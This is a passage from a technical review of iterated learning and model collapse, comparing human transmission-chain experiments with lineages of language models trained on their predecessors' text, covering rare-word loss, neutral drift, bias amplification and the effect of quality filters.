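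The simulations had led the researchers to expect compositional languages even without a filter, so the loss of words surprised them. The simulated networks' learning rule may explain the difference. Whenever a network saw a word with one object, the rule weakened the word's links to features that the object did not have, which made it hard for one word to spread to many objects. The students evidently had no similar bias strong enough to prevent this. The bottleneck favours languages that are easy to rebuild from a sample, and a language with two words is even easier to rebuild than a compositional one. A lineage of language models trained on unfiltered text is similar to the chains of students without a filter, so its output could become more regular simply because the models make fewer distinctions.

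### Compression and communication

A filter that removes duplicates is a crude substitute for conversation. *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues, 2015) used actual communication instead. Two people learned the same artificial language for 12 scenes, each combining one of three shapes with one of four textures. They then played a game, taking turns to type a word while the other person tried to pick the right scene from several. A new pair then learned the words that one of them had used at the end of the game.

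These chains developed compositional languages, in which one part of a word typically described the shape and another the texture. In a second version of the experiment, the same two people kept playing without newcomers. Their languages remained expressive but largely holistic. Once two people have learned an arbitrary word for each of 12 scenes, they have little reason to change it.

The researchers explain this as a trade-off between learning and communication. Learning favours languages that can be compressed into a short set of rules, while communication favours languages that distinguish between meanings. A language with one word for everything is the most compressible but is useless for communication. A holistic language works well for communication but takes a long time to learn. A compositional language is a compromise that distinguishes between meanings and can still be compressed.

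Habits from the languages participants already spoke don't seem to explain the structure on their own. The 2008 participants also spoke compositional languages, and without the filter their chains lost most of their words. The 2015 study also included a simulation in which the learners had no previous language. It had four meanings (two features with two values each) and four possible words, which allows $4^4=256$ languages. Four of these use the same word for everything. Another 24 have a different word for each meaning, and of those, eight are compositional and the other 16 are holistic. The simulated learners were Bayesian, with a prior that favoured languages with short descriptions. With learning alone, the chains ended up with one-word languages, and with communication alone they ended up with holistic ones. Compositional languages emerged only when the simulation included both learning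 and communication.

### Does it take new learners?

In *Compositional structure can emerge without generational transmission*, Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019) agree that both pressures are necessary but argue that the pressure to compress need not come from new learners. In their view, the pairs who kept playing in the 2015 experiment could memorise everything because each person had only one partner and a small, fixed set of scenes, whereas real speakers talk to many people about a growing number of things.

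They tested this with six groups of four people, who switched partners within their group every round and used an invented language to describe moving shapes. The groups started with eight scenes and ended with 23. No one joined or left. Over the rounds, the similarity between scenes became more closely correlated with the similarity between their labels, and the correlation reached about 0.6 in some groups. One participant's label for a certain shape moving up and to the right was *hakima-hi-mwahp*, where *hakima* meant the shape, *hi* up and *mwahp* right.

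Raviv and colleagues then combined these groups with 18 others, for a total of 144 people. The number of partners a person had talked to predicted how structured that person's language was. The number of scenes made no difference once the analysis accounted for partners. Their effects are hard to separate, though, because both numbers grew as the game went on.

This is good evidence against the claim that compositional languages need generations. Raviv and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which even some pairs, 12 percent, developed compositional codes without them. But they acknowledge that several teams have replicated the 2015 contrast, including with artificial sign languages. A later paper, *Cumulative cultural evolution, population structure and the origin of combinatoriality*, still relies on the 2015 result.

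Defenders of the original account could reply that a new partner is partly a new learner, because they haven't heard the words others have agreed on. This seems reasonable, but it means conceding that generations matter only as one way of making people deal with words they haven't memorised. Kirby describes an experiment he did with Monica Tamariz that supports this broader view. People in a chain each copied an abstract drawing made by the previous person. When they had to draw from memory, the drawings became simpler along the chain, as measured by how far a computer could compress the image files. When the original stayed in view, the drawings changed but didn't become simpler.

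This suggests that pressure towards structure may be weaker in an inherit lineage of language models than in a restart lineage. Inherited weights may preserve arbitrary details that the latest training text doesn't contain, much as the pairs who kept playing remembered their arbitrary words.

### Iterated learning as a training method

Some machine-learning researchers have deliberately built the bottleneck into training. A large neural network can often memorise its training data, and it may then fail on new combinations of familiar things. Periodically replacing it with a fresh network that gets only limited training should favour whatever is quick to learn, which tends to be the regular patterns.

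In 2020 Yi Ren and others tried this with small networks that had to communicate about objects. Each new pair trained briefly on the previous pair's messages, practised the communication task together, and then produced messages for the next pair. The networks developed compositional languages. In 2023 Ren and colleagues applied the method to larger networks to help them generalise to new combinations of features.

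Zheng and others extended the idea in 2024 to vision-language models, which learn to match pictures with captions. These models can recognise the objects in a picture but may confuse a red cube beside a blue ball with a blue cube beside a red ball. During training, the researchers repeatedly reset one of the model's two halves, so that it had to learn again to work with the other. Ren, Guo and colleagues report in *Bias Amplification in LLM Evolution* (2024) that this made the part that processes pictures more compositional as well.

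Ren and colleagues also give a general account of why such methods work. Each generation goes through three steps. A learner with prior $P_0(h)$ updates on the previous generation's data. It then tries out its hypotheses on a task and discards those that fail, which leaves a set $\mathcal{H}_{\mathrm{eff}}$ of hypotheses that work. Finally it adopts the most probable remaining hypothesis and produces data from it. They argue that such a chain converges to

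$$h^*=\arg\max_{h\in\mathcal{H}_{\mathrm{eff}}}P_0(h)$$

This is the hypothesis that the learners initially favoured most among those that do the job. The result is about maximizers, with an added filter that removes hypotheses that fail at the job. It also fits the experiments on people. Among the 256 miniature languages, a prior for simplicity favours the four one-word languages if every language is allowed. If the task rules out ambiguity, 24 languages remain, and the eight compositional ones are the simplest.

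The proof adapts a standard result about the expectation–maximization algorithm. That algorithm can get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so real chains may also stop short of $h^*$. The formula also doesn't require the favoured hypothesis to be a good one. Ren and colleagues point out that language models which repeatedly refine or train on their own outputs go through much the same steps, and that the process can amplify harmful biases as readily as useful ones. In one of their tests, a language model made up phrases for a given acronym. It already favoured short, common words, and the repeated process strengthened this tendency more when it changed the model's weights than when it changed only the examples in the prompt. They recommend first finding out what a model favours, then designing the task to rule out unwanted results.

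## What is forgotten first when models train on their predecessors' text?

Iterated learning theory predicts that a lineage of models first loses whatever is rare in its training text and missing from the models' prior. This is easiest to check in lineages trained only on model-written text, because no outside text can replace what disappears.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the training of models on their predecessors' output widely known. It describes two stages of collapse. In the early stage, models lose information about the tails of the original distribution, where the improbable events are. In the late stage, the output narrows until it has little in common with the original data.

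Shumailov et al. attribute model collapse to three kinds of error. Statistical error, which they consider the main cause, arises because a finite sample misses rare cases. Expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the data, such as when a single bell curve is fitted to data with two peaks. On its own, this error does all its damage in the first generation, because each later model imitates the output of a model of the same kind, which it can represent. Approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may not find the best available model even with unlimited data.

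Their main experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They fine-tuned the model on the real text, cut that text into blocks of 64 tokens, and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. The continuations became the training set for the next generation, and so on for nine generations. They measured each model's perplexity on real text:

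$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Fine-tuning on the real text lowered OPT-125m's perplexity from 115 to 34, which means the model was then as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. The lineages then worsened by 20 to 28 points. Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced. After a passage about English parish churches, the last generation wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

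Two features of the design make it hard to tell how much of this loss came from finite samples. The prompts were human text in every generation, so some human text still entered each lineage. The models also generated text by beam search, which keeps the five most probable continuations at each step instead of drawing tokens at random. Like a very low temperature, this removes rare words that ordinary sampling would often have kept. Repetitive output does not explain the decline, because a penalty on repeated phrases made perplexity worse.

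### How a finite sample loses rare words

The loss from sampling alone is easy to calculate. If a word has probability $p$ and a model writes $N$ tokens, the chance that the word never appears is

$$(1-p)^N\approx e^{-pN}$$

The chance that a rare word is missing depends only on $pN$, the number of times it is expected to appear. A word expected once is missing 37 percent of the time, a word expected three times is missing 5 percent of the time, and a word expected ten times is missing about one time in 22,000.

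Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how these losses compound when each model learns the word frequencies in its training text exactly. Their result is easiest to follow by thinking of each occurrence of a word as having descendants. One occurrence leaves one copy in the next generation's text on average, but the actual number varies. Let $q_k$ be the chance that an occurrence has no descendants left after $k$ generations. This happens only if the lines of all its copies die out within $k-1$ generations, which gives

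$$q_k=e^{-(1-q_{k-1})},\qquad q_0=0$$

A word that occurs $c$ times in the original text disappears only if all $c$ lines die out, so it survives with probability $1-q_k^{\,c}$. For rare words, this gives:

| Occurrences in the original text | Still present after 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 27% | 16% | 2% |
| 3 | 95% | 61% | 40% | 6% |
| 10 | over 99% | 96% | 82% | 18% |
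| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 86% |

The time it takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text. A word that occurred 10 times has an even chance of lasting about 27 generations, and one that occurred 30 times, about 84. Suresh and colleagues compared their formula with lineages of n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it by counting how often each sequence occurs. The models trained on wikitext-2 and generated a million tokens per generation, and the share of the vocabulary that survived was close to the prediction.

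Suresh and colleagues conclude that forgetting is slow when samples are large. This is true of any particular word, since a larger sample of the same kind of text contains more occurrences of it. But a larger sample also contains more words that occur only once, and the first row of the table applies to those words whatever the sample size. The same arithmetic applies to a fact that appears in a single sentence, but its chance of surviving is probably lower because the next model has to reproduce the whole sentence correctly.

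This process does not favour common words over rare ones. The average number of occurrences stays the same from one generation to the next, so the few words that survive by chance must become more common. Of the words that started with one occurrence, 16 percent are still present after ten generations, and these average about six occurrences each. If the process continues long enough, a single word makes up the whole text. A word that made up 5 percent of the original has a 5 percent chance of being that word, but with a million tokens per generation, reaching that point takes on the order of a million generations.

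### How variance shrinks

Something similar happens to quantities that vary continuously. Suppose each generation fits a bell curve to $n$ numbers and then draws $n$ new numbers from it for the next generation. With the standard estimate of the variance, which is correct on average, the variance changes from one generation to the next according to

$$\sigma_{k+1}^2=\sigma_k^2\cdot\frac{\chi^2_{n-1}}{n-1}$$

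where $\chi^2_{n-1}$ is a random quantity with an average of $n-1$. The factor that multiplies the variance therefore averages exactly 1, yet the variance of every chain eventually goes to zero. The reason is that the errors multiply. If the variance rises by half in one generation and falls by half in the next, it ends up at 75 percent of where it started. For large $n$, the variance of a typical chain after $k$ generations is about $e^{-k/n}$ times the original. With 100 numbers per generation, the standard deviation halves in about 140 generations.

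Suresh and colleagues prove an upper limit on how long this can take:

$$\Pr(\sigma_k>\epsilon)\le\frac{\sigma_0}{\epsilon}\,e^{-k/(4n-1)}$$

The time to collapse grows at most in proportion to the sample size. In 25 simulated chains that all began with the same bell curve, the standard deviation shrank towards zero every time, but the averages settled at different values.

### Why these chains don't end at a prior

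In the Bayesian theory, chains that start from different data should end up alike. The chains above end up in different places even when they start from the same data. They break the theorem's condition that a chain must be able to leave every state, because a model that estimates probabilities purely by counting never produces a word that is missing from its training data.

Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves that when a lineage of models trained on their predecessors' text replaces all of that text in each generation, its word frequencies follow the Wright–Fisher model of neutral drift exactly. The comparison to genetic drift is older than the debate about model collapse. *Structural Drift* (2012) described chains in which each learner estimates a model from its teacher's output and passes samples to its student, and treated the result as a form of genetic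 drift.

Smoothing makes it possible to recover a lost word. It means adding a small amount to every count, so that no word has a probability of zero. The learner in Reali and Griffiths's two-word model does this by adding $\alpha/2$ to the count of each word, and its estimate can be rewritten as

$$\frac{x+\alpha/2}{N+\alpha}=(1-m)\,\frac{x}{N}+m\cdot\frac{1}{2},\qquad m=\frac{\alpha}{N+\alpha}$$

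Each new use effectively copies an old one with probability $1-m$ and otherwise picks one of the two words by a coin toss. The coin toss corresponds to mutation in the Wright–Fisher model. In a long text, a lost word comes back about $\alpha/2$ times per generation on average. The prior acts on the chain through this mutation, which is why the chain's state eventually stops depending on where it started.

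*Words as alleles* (Reali and Griffiths, 2010) uses the same model to explain why rarer words are more likely to die out in human languages. Ventura, Plotkin and Roberts note that corpus studies have found that rare words are replaced at higher rates. Rare items are therefore the most likely to be lost in both human and machine transmission, although selection could also contribute to the human pattern.

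Smoothing helps only if the prior contains what the chain has lost. A learner with two possible words can easily recover the missing one, but a model that spreads a little probability over every possible string of letters will mostly add misspellings rather than recover lost words.

N-gram models often use another remedy, back-off. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, but if it has never seen those two together, it uses only the previous one. Riis points out that such models tend to lose contexts before they lose words, since a particular pair of words is usually rarer than either word alone. The text stays fluent but becomes more generic. Riis demonstrates this with lineages of trigram models that started from Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction and wrote 120,000 tokens in each of ten generations. As rare contexts disappeared, the models relied more often on shorter ones.

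Riis proves that with unlimited text, any consistent set of n-gram frequencies would pass unchanged from each n-gram model to the next. Anything these models lose after the first fit therefore comes from finite samples.

Other kinds of model can lose information even with unlimited data. Diffusion models, widely used to generate images, start from random noise and remove it step by step. Because the calculation becomes unstable near the end, they stop slightly early and leave a little noise in the output. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, analyse lineages in which every model otherwise learns perfectly. The noise accumulates over the generations and blurs fine structure before coarse structure. As the share of fresh data approaches zero, the final distribution approaches a standard bell curve, whatever the original data looked like. This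 is much closer to what iterated learning theory predicts, since the end state depends on the learner and not on the starting point.

### Rare words in trained lineages

Neutral drift gives exact predictions, so it is useful even where it is wrong. Blythe (2011) proposed it as a null model for language change, a baseline for what would happen if only random copying were at work. A departure from that baseline would show that some other process is involved.

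*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) applied this test to lineages of language models. The first set used trigram models trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or Melville's *Moby-Dick*. Each generation trained on 30,000 tokens that the previous one had written, for 12 generations, and Le ran five copies of each lineage. Le counted how many rare words, those outside the book's 1,000 most common, appeared in each generation's training text, relative to the first generation's.

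For the baseline, Le drew words at random according to their frequencies in the previous generation's text, without using the models. The baseline had no adjustable parameters. After 12 generations, it predicted retained fractions of 0.20 for Darwin and 0.18 for Melville, which matched the trained lineages to two decimal places.

The size of the loss makes sense given the survival formula above. A word that occurs once has a 14 percent chance of lasting 12 generations, and one that occurs twice has a 25 percent chance. Le's models used smoothing, but it added only a hundredth of an occurrence to each count, in a component with a tenth of the total weight. This was apparently too little to bring back many lost words.

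The text also became much worse in ways that the count of rare words doesn't capture. Perplexity on human text rose 7.7-fold for Darwin and 4.1-fold for Melville. The last generation trained on Darwin produced the sentence "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept."

Le also trained a small neural network from scratch on Darwin's text, one character at a time. After six generations, it kept only 4 percent of the rare words. Much of the loss came in the first generation, because the network misspelled most rare words. Unlike a trigram model, it could in principle have written any lost word again, but its errors introduced non-words faster than they restored real ones.

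OPT-125m behaved differently in Le's experiment, which used the same model and dataset as Shumailov and colleagues but removed the two complications in their design. The models generated text without a human prompt and sampled at a temperature of 1 instead of using beam search. In these restart lineages, each generation trained on 4,000 blocks of 64 tokens from the previous one.

| Lineage | Generations | Rare words kept | Neutral drift predicts |
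|---|---|---|---|
| Trigram model, Darwin | 12 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Trigram model, Melville | 12 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| OPT-125m, wikitext-2 | 10 | 0.59 | 0.33 |

The OPT lineages kept 75 percent of their rare words in the first copy, slightly less than the 78 percent predicted from drift alone. Over the next nine generations they lost about a fifth of what remained, while drift would have removed more than half. Le fitted a simple formula to these results in which 28 percent of the rare words have an 82 percent chance of disappearing in each generation and the rest have a 2 percent chance. The first group may consist mostly of names and technical terms that the base model had barely learned, but Le did not test this.

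Sampling alone can't explain why the lineages kept so many words, because it never brings a lost word back. Le's main candidate explanation is that every generation starts from the same pre-trained weights, which encode a vocabulary far larger than any one training set. In the Wright–Fisher model, these weights correspond to a source of mutation that mostly produces real words. The result supports the prediction that a restart lineage keeps what its base model had already learned. It does not show that OPT lineages converge to the same end state, since they all started from the same collection of text and ran for only ten generations.

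The 0.59 probably also overstates how much the lineages kept, because a word counts as present if it appears anywhere in the training text, even in a sentence where it makes no sense. Perplexity on human text rose from 47 to 102, so the later models were much worse at predicting human text, including how it uses those words. Shumailov and colleagues found a smaller rise. A likely reason is that their experiment used human prompts, though the training and sampling methods also differed.

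### Forecasting the loss from a single generation

Word counts alone are enough to predict the loss of rare words in a trigram model, but predicting it in a neural network also requires knowing how the network handles rare examples. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) propose measuring this in individual models and calculating the rest of the forecast.

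The experiments used small models that generate points in a plane or simple pictures. Each generation trained on 128 examples, some of them fresh and the rest from the previous model. The experiments measured how likely a lineage was to lose the core of a rare group, meaning its most typical members. A lineage counted as a failure if, after six rounds, the core's share of the output was less than half its share of the real data.

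The researchers first calculate the exact probability of each possible number of rare examples in the next training set. They then train many models on sets with different numbers of rare examples and record how often each model generates rare ones. Combining these results gives a table of transition probabilities like the one in the Bayesian theory, but based on measurements instead of Bayes' rule. Applying the table six times gives the forecast. The method also needs a few short pilot chains, so the forecasts don't rest on single generations alone.

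Zhang and colleagues finalized their forecasts before running the lineages that tested them. For nine of the ten types of model that generated points, the predicted risk of failure was off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. For the tenth, a standard version of the diffusion method DDIM, the average error was 16.4 points. The DDIM models' behaviour changed from one generation to the next, so a table measured in advance no longer described them. The convergence theorem has the same weakness, since it assumes that every generation learns the same way.

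The tests on pictures of clothing also showed how a lineage can lose a rare group even when the group doesn't appear to shrink. The rare group was bags, and the researchers added noise to the generated pictures before retraining. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their original share. The noise had pushed pictures of other items into the category and typical bags away from its centre. Counting how often a rare word or topic appears could miss the same kind of loss in a language model.

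## Do language models change over generations in the way the theory predicts?

Chains of simple word-counting models closely follow neutral drift, but pre-trained language models start with strong biases. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) predicts that a chain of pre-trained models will steadily amplify those biases.

In their analysis, every learner starts with the same prior $P_0(h)$, sees $m$ examples from the previous learner, and adopts the most probable hypothesis. If $m$ is large, the learner in generation $t$ in effect chooses the hypothesis that maximises

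$$\frac{1}{m}\log P_0(h)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(d\mid h_{t-1})\,\|\,p(d\mid h)\big)$$

The first term favours hypotheses with a high prior probability. The second penalises hypotheses whose data would look different from the previous learner's. Keeping the old hypothesis $h_{t-1}$ makes the penalty zero, so a new hypothesis can replace it only if the new one has a higher prior probability. The chain can therefore move towards hypotheses the learners favour but never away from them.

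The expression also shows how the bottleneck works. A learner switches hypotheses only if the gain in log prior exceeds $m$ times the divergence. If the divergence is 0.02, a learner who sees 50 examples switches only if the new hypothesis has more than about 2.7 times the prior probability of the old one. With 500 examples, the ratio would have to exceed about 22,000. With very few examples, the formula no longer holds, because chance differences between samples can push the chain in any direction.

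### Are language models samplers or maximizers?

To apply this analysis to language models, Ren and colleagues assume that in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference. In-context learning means that a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. On this view, the model answers a new question $x$ by averaging over the patterns that the examples $d$ might follow:

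$$P(y\mid x,d)=\sum_h P(y\mid x,h)\,P(h\mid d)$$

But drawing an answer from this average is the same as drawing a hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability and answering according to it. Samplers do this, and a chain of samplers converges to the prior without amplifying it. The proof of amplification assumes maximizers. Ren and colleagues address this by assuming that the model sees enough examples for one hypothesis to dominate. A low temperature would also make a model behave more like a maximizer. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, warn that neural networks are still far from ideal Bayesian learners, and that ignoring the difference risks turning iterated learning into model collapse.

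Ren and colleagues' clearest test used a puzzle about five objects and a light. A rule states whether each object turns the light on, leaves it off, or has an undetermined effect, so there are $3^5=243$ possible rules. A model received some examples, stated a rule, and generated new examples based on it. The next copy of the model received only the new examples. Over the generations, probability became concentrated on a single rule, and did so faster at low temperatures.

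The researchers then introduced a bias by renaming one object "screen" and adding to the prompt an irrelevant sentence about turning off the screen after the experiment. This made the models more inclined to propose rules in which the screen was "off", and the inclination grew along the chain. When the examples gave only weak evidence against such rules, the probability of "off" approached 1 at five of the six strengths of bias they tried. Stronger evidence slowed the growth, as Bayes' rule predicts.

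Not every model behaved this way. In a related test, Claude 3 Haiku and two versions of GPT-3.5 ended with the screen "off" in 70 to 90 percent of chains, but Mixtral-8x7B did so in only 20 percent. The final rules explained an average of only 4.8 to 6.4 of the eight original examples. When a program checked each proposed rule against those examples and reported the errors, the average rose to between 6.5 and 7.7. But this check reintroduced the original data in every generation, so the models were no longer learning only from their predecessors.

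The acronym test gave similar results. The models preferred acronyms that are also common words. In chains where these acronyms made up 20 to 50 percent of the first examples, they made up at least 92 percent by the end. When the researchers passed on only acronyms that are not common words, the share ended between 25 and 50 percent.

In one experiment that changed the model's weights, Ren and colleagues repeatedly had LLaMA-2-7B write several answers to a question and a second model rank them by helpfulness. They then trained LLaMA to make the best answer more likely and the worst less likely. The answers grew longer over the rounds, which the researchers interpret as amplification of an existing bias. But the second model may also have ranked long answers higher. When the researchers told it to favor concise answers, the answers grew more slowly and stayed about as helpful. The experiment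 therefore doesn't show how much of the bias came from LLaMA and how much from the ranking.

Bias amplification may also be a different process from model collapse. In *Bias Amplification*, Ze Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a right-leaning political bias grew over generations of GPT-2 even when they took measures that reduced collapse. They linked the two effects to different sets of neurons.

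Other researchers have studied chains that rewrite text without any training. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, had models rephrase a text, continue it or take inspiration from it 50 times in a row. The team then fitted a straight line to predict each property of the final text from its initial value, much like the equation for the two-language chain. Every slope implied a fixed point, which they call an attractor. Open-ended tasks had stronger attractors than rephrasing did, and toxicity soon fell to almost zero. The researchers avoid calling attractors priors because they doubt that models have priors in the way people do. Facts can also change in such chains. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had a model translate news stories into another language and back 100 times. By the end of the Thai chain, a story about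 a lorry driver fined for dropping slabs had become one about a car that received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it. French caused much less distortion. Because no model in these chains learns from a whole training set, they provide little evidence about which knowledge survives training.

### Ten generations of LLaMA-2 and Mistral

In September 2024, two months after Shumailov and colleagues' paper, *Nature* published a one-page letter titled *AI model collapse might be prevented by studying human language transmission*. Kenny Smith, Simon Kirby, Shangmin Guo and Thomas Griffiths wrote it, and several of them are among the main developers of iterated learning theory. A separate paper by a different Guo and colleagues tests the idea on two large language models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B.

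These restart lineages ran for ten generations, with five runs per condition. The models wrote 50,000 passages per generation by continuing 50-token prompts at a temperature of 0.8, with nucleus sampling at 95 percent.

They measured compositionality as the correlation between how similar two sentences are in meaning and how similar they are in grammatical structure. Two sentences that both describe someone giving a thing to someone else, with the words in the same order, count as similar in both respects. The results for LLaMA-2 were:

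| Generation | Compositionality, no filter | Compositionality, quality filter | Regularity of verb forms, no filter | Distinct words, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting text | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 28,412 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 26,831 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 23,247 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 19,863 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 16,541 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 14,209 |

Without a filter, compositionality rose from 0.41 to 0.47 and then fell to 0.31. Mistral's compositionality changed in almost the same way. The models' scores on a test of interpreting new combinations of familiar words also rose, from 34 to 39 percent, and then fell to 21 percent.

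Guo and colleagues consider the rise and fall their most important result, because they expect ordinary model collapse to cause only a decline. They explain it with the two pressures from the human experiments. Repeated learning compresses the language, which at first makes it more systematic. But nothing rewards the models for being understood, so the language eventually loses distinctions.

This differs from the steady amplification that Ren and colleagues predict. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to fine-tuning, which can reorganise what a model has learned, whereas in-context learning doesn't change the weights. The two results may also be compatible. If the models favour simplicity, their language could become steadily simpler and still pass through a compositional stage, because a compositional language is simpler than an irregular one but more complex than one with hardly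 any distinctions.

Researchers disagree about whether the final decline should happen. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* analyses simplified networks and predicts that a chain can stabilise on structured data. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) points out that a chain can lose expressivity unless something prevents it, in both human experiments and theoretical models.

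### The regular starting text

Compositionality might have risen simply because the models cleaned up messy human text. To test this, Guo and colleagues started other lineages with passages from an artificial grammar that had no irregular verbs and used consistent sentence patterns. In these lineages, compositionality began at 0.52, reached 0.54 in the third generation and fell to 0.33 by the tenth.

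They conclude that cleaning up can't explain the rise. But the rise in these lineages was only 0.02, and they ran five copies. They note that with so few runs, their 95 percent confidence intervals would contain the true value only 81 to 83 percent of the time. Five runs are probably enough to establish the larger effects, such as the fall from 0.47 to 0.31, but not a rise this small.

Another problem is that, in the published procedure, the original base model writes the training text for the first generation, so no model trains on the starting text itself. The starting text seems to affect the lineage only through the prompts, if at all.

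This also weakens otherwise good evidence for the theory's most distinctive prediction, that lineages with different starting data end up alike. The lineages with natural and artificial starting text ended at 0.31 and 0.33, a difference no larger than those between copies of the natural lineage, which ranged from 0.29 to 0.33. But if the starting text hardly influenced what the models learned, the lineages would have ended up alike anyway.

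### Which results would tail loss also predict?

Guo and colleagues also tracked 50 types of grammatical construction. After ten generations without a filter, the rarest quarter kept 32 percent of its original entropy, while the most common quarter kept 88 percent. Allowing for errors in identifying rare constructions could raise the 32 percent figure to about 39 percent at most. Iterated learning theory predicts this pattern, but so does any account in which rare items disappear first.

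They argue that the theory also predicts its shape, which is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of frequency. They compare the models with a curve from research on people and report an $R^2$ of 0.94, but this number seems to measure how well a line fits the models' own results.

Neutral drift produces much the same shape. The survival formula for rare words predicts that 16 percent of words that occurred once in the original text last ten generations, compared with 40 percent of those that occurred three times and 82 percent of those that occurred ten times. These points lie almost on a straight line on a logarithmic scale ($R^2$ of about 0.98). The two accounts are hard to separate here partly because, as Blythe notes, Reali and Griffiths derived neutral drift from a model of Bayesian learners.

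The kind of construction seemed to matter too. Basic patterns such as simple transitive sentences lasted 8.7 generations on average, while constructions that depend on context, such as "It was Mary who called", lasted 4.2. Guo and colleagues suggest that models are better at grammatical form than at using language appropriately. But the logarithm of a construction's frequency correlated with how long it lasted at 0.73, which accounts for about half of the variation. Separating the two explanations would require comparing different kinds of construction that are equally common.

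However, the losses were much larger than finite samples alone would cause. If the models' passages were about as long as the original ones, each generation wrote roughly 10 million tokens. Under the frequency curve that Guo and colleagues fitted, even the rarest of the 28,412 original words would then occur about 20 times. Over ten generations, drift would remove only about 2 percent of words that rare, yet half of the whole vocabulary disappeared.

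The effect of the bottleneck supports the same conclusion. With 5,000 passages per generation rather than 50,000, compositionality peaked in the first or second generation instead of the third, and the lineages approached their final state by generation 15 instead of an estimated 25 to 30. The theory correctly predicts that a narrower bottleneck speeds up change, but the change was only about twice as fast. Drift would have made it about ten times faster, and in the two-language Bayesian example, a tenfold difference in data changed the speed about 250-fold. Something that doesn't depend on the number of passages must be causing much of the change.

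The sampling settings are an obvious candidate. Suppose that 60 percent of people use one of two competing words, and that every model learns its training text perfectly. Sampling at a temperature of 0.8 raises the more common word's share to 62 percent after one generation and 98 percent after ten, no matter how much text the models write. In the experiment, lower temperatures increased the losses. The entropy of the constructions ended at 3.5 bits at a temperature of 1, 3.1 bits at 0.8 and 2.6 bits at 0.5.

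Guo and colleagues treat low temperature as a narrower bottleneck, but unlike a small random sample, it also systematically favours common choices. Even at a temperature of 1, nucleus sampling presumably still removed unlikely words. Le's OPT-125m lineages, which sampled at a temperature of 1, kept more rare words than drift predicts, though the model and data also differed.

### "Wringed" and "goed"

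Verbs became more regular in a way that tail loss does not explain. Regularity rose from 0.62 to 0.87 in English, from 0.48 to 0.70 in German and from 0.71 to 0.91 in Turkish. Rare irregular forms changed first. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, while "went" mostly lasted until the tenth.

In human writing, "wrung" is far more common than "wringed". A process that only removed rare forms would keep "wrung" or lose the verb altogether. To produce "wringed", a model has to apply the general -ed rule, which suggests that its own bias contributes to the change. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes how chains of human learners also lose unpredictable variation. The rise in regularity may be better evidence for iterated learning than the rise and fall in compositionality, although Guo and colleagues class it as a result that ordinary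 collapse would also predict.

The result is also surprising, because every generation started from a base model trained on many examples of "went" and "was", yet the tenth generation wrote "goed" and "beed". Nucleus sampling should usually have removed such unlikely forms before another model could learn them. The finding needs replication before it can count as strong evidence.

### A doubtful sign of narrowing

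Guo and colleagues cite a fall in the Zipf exponent, from 1.07 to 0.82, as part of their evidence that the distribution of words narrowed. In most texts, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to $r^{-\alpha}$, where $r$ is its rank from most to least common and $\alpha$ is the Zipf exponent.

But a lower exponent means that frequency declines more slowly with rank, so the text uses its words more evenly. Taken literally, the fitted exponents and vocabulary sizes imply that the 100 most common words fell from 57 to 30 percent of the text. Entropy would have risen from about 9.4 to 11.7 bits per word, even though half the vocabulary had disappeared. The fitted curve may describe the text poorly, but either way the exponent is not good evidence of narrowing. The fall in the number of distinct words is much clearer evidence.

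### What did the quality filter add?

Guo and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, all 50,000 passages went on to the next generation. In the second, a random 70 percent did. In the third, a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, chose the best 70 percent. It scored passages on whether it could answer questions from them, whether their statements were consistent, and whether a summary preserved their meaning.

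After ten generations, compositionality was 0.31 with no filter, 0.33 with the random filter and 0.48 with the quality filter. The entropy of the constructions was 3.1, 3.2 and 4.3 bits, respectively. Both filters removed the same number of passages, so the benefit must have come from which passages the quality filter kept.

Part of the difference may arise because they calculated compositionality only from passages that had passed the filter. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models themselves also did better on the test with new combinations of words, scoring 41 percent with the quality filter and 21 percent without one.

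Guo and colleagues interpret the filter as communicative pressure, comparable to the need for a partner to understand a message in the human experiments. But the larger model also brought in information from outside the lineage, because it had learned from a vast amount of human text and could select passages that were more like human language. In theory, choosing 35,000 of 50,000 passages can convey up to about 44,000 bits of information. That is tiny compared with the information in the passages themselves, but the lineage received it again in every generation. In the human experiments, the partners had learned the same artificial language, so neither could supply words that the chain had already lost.

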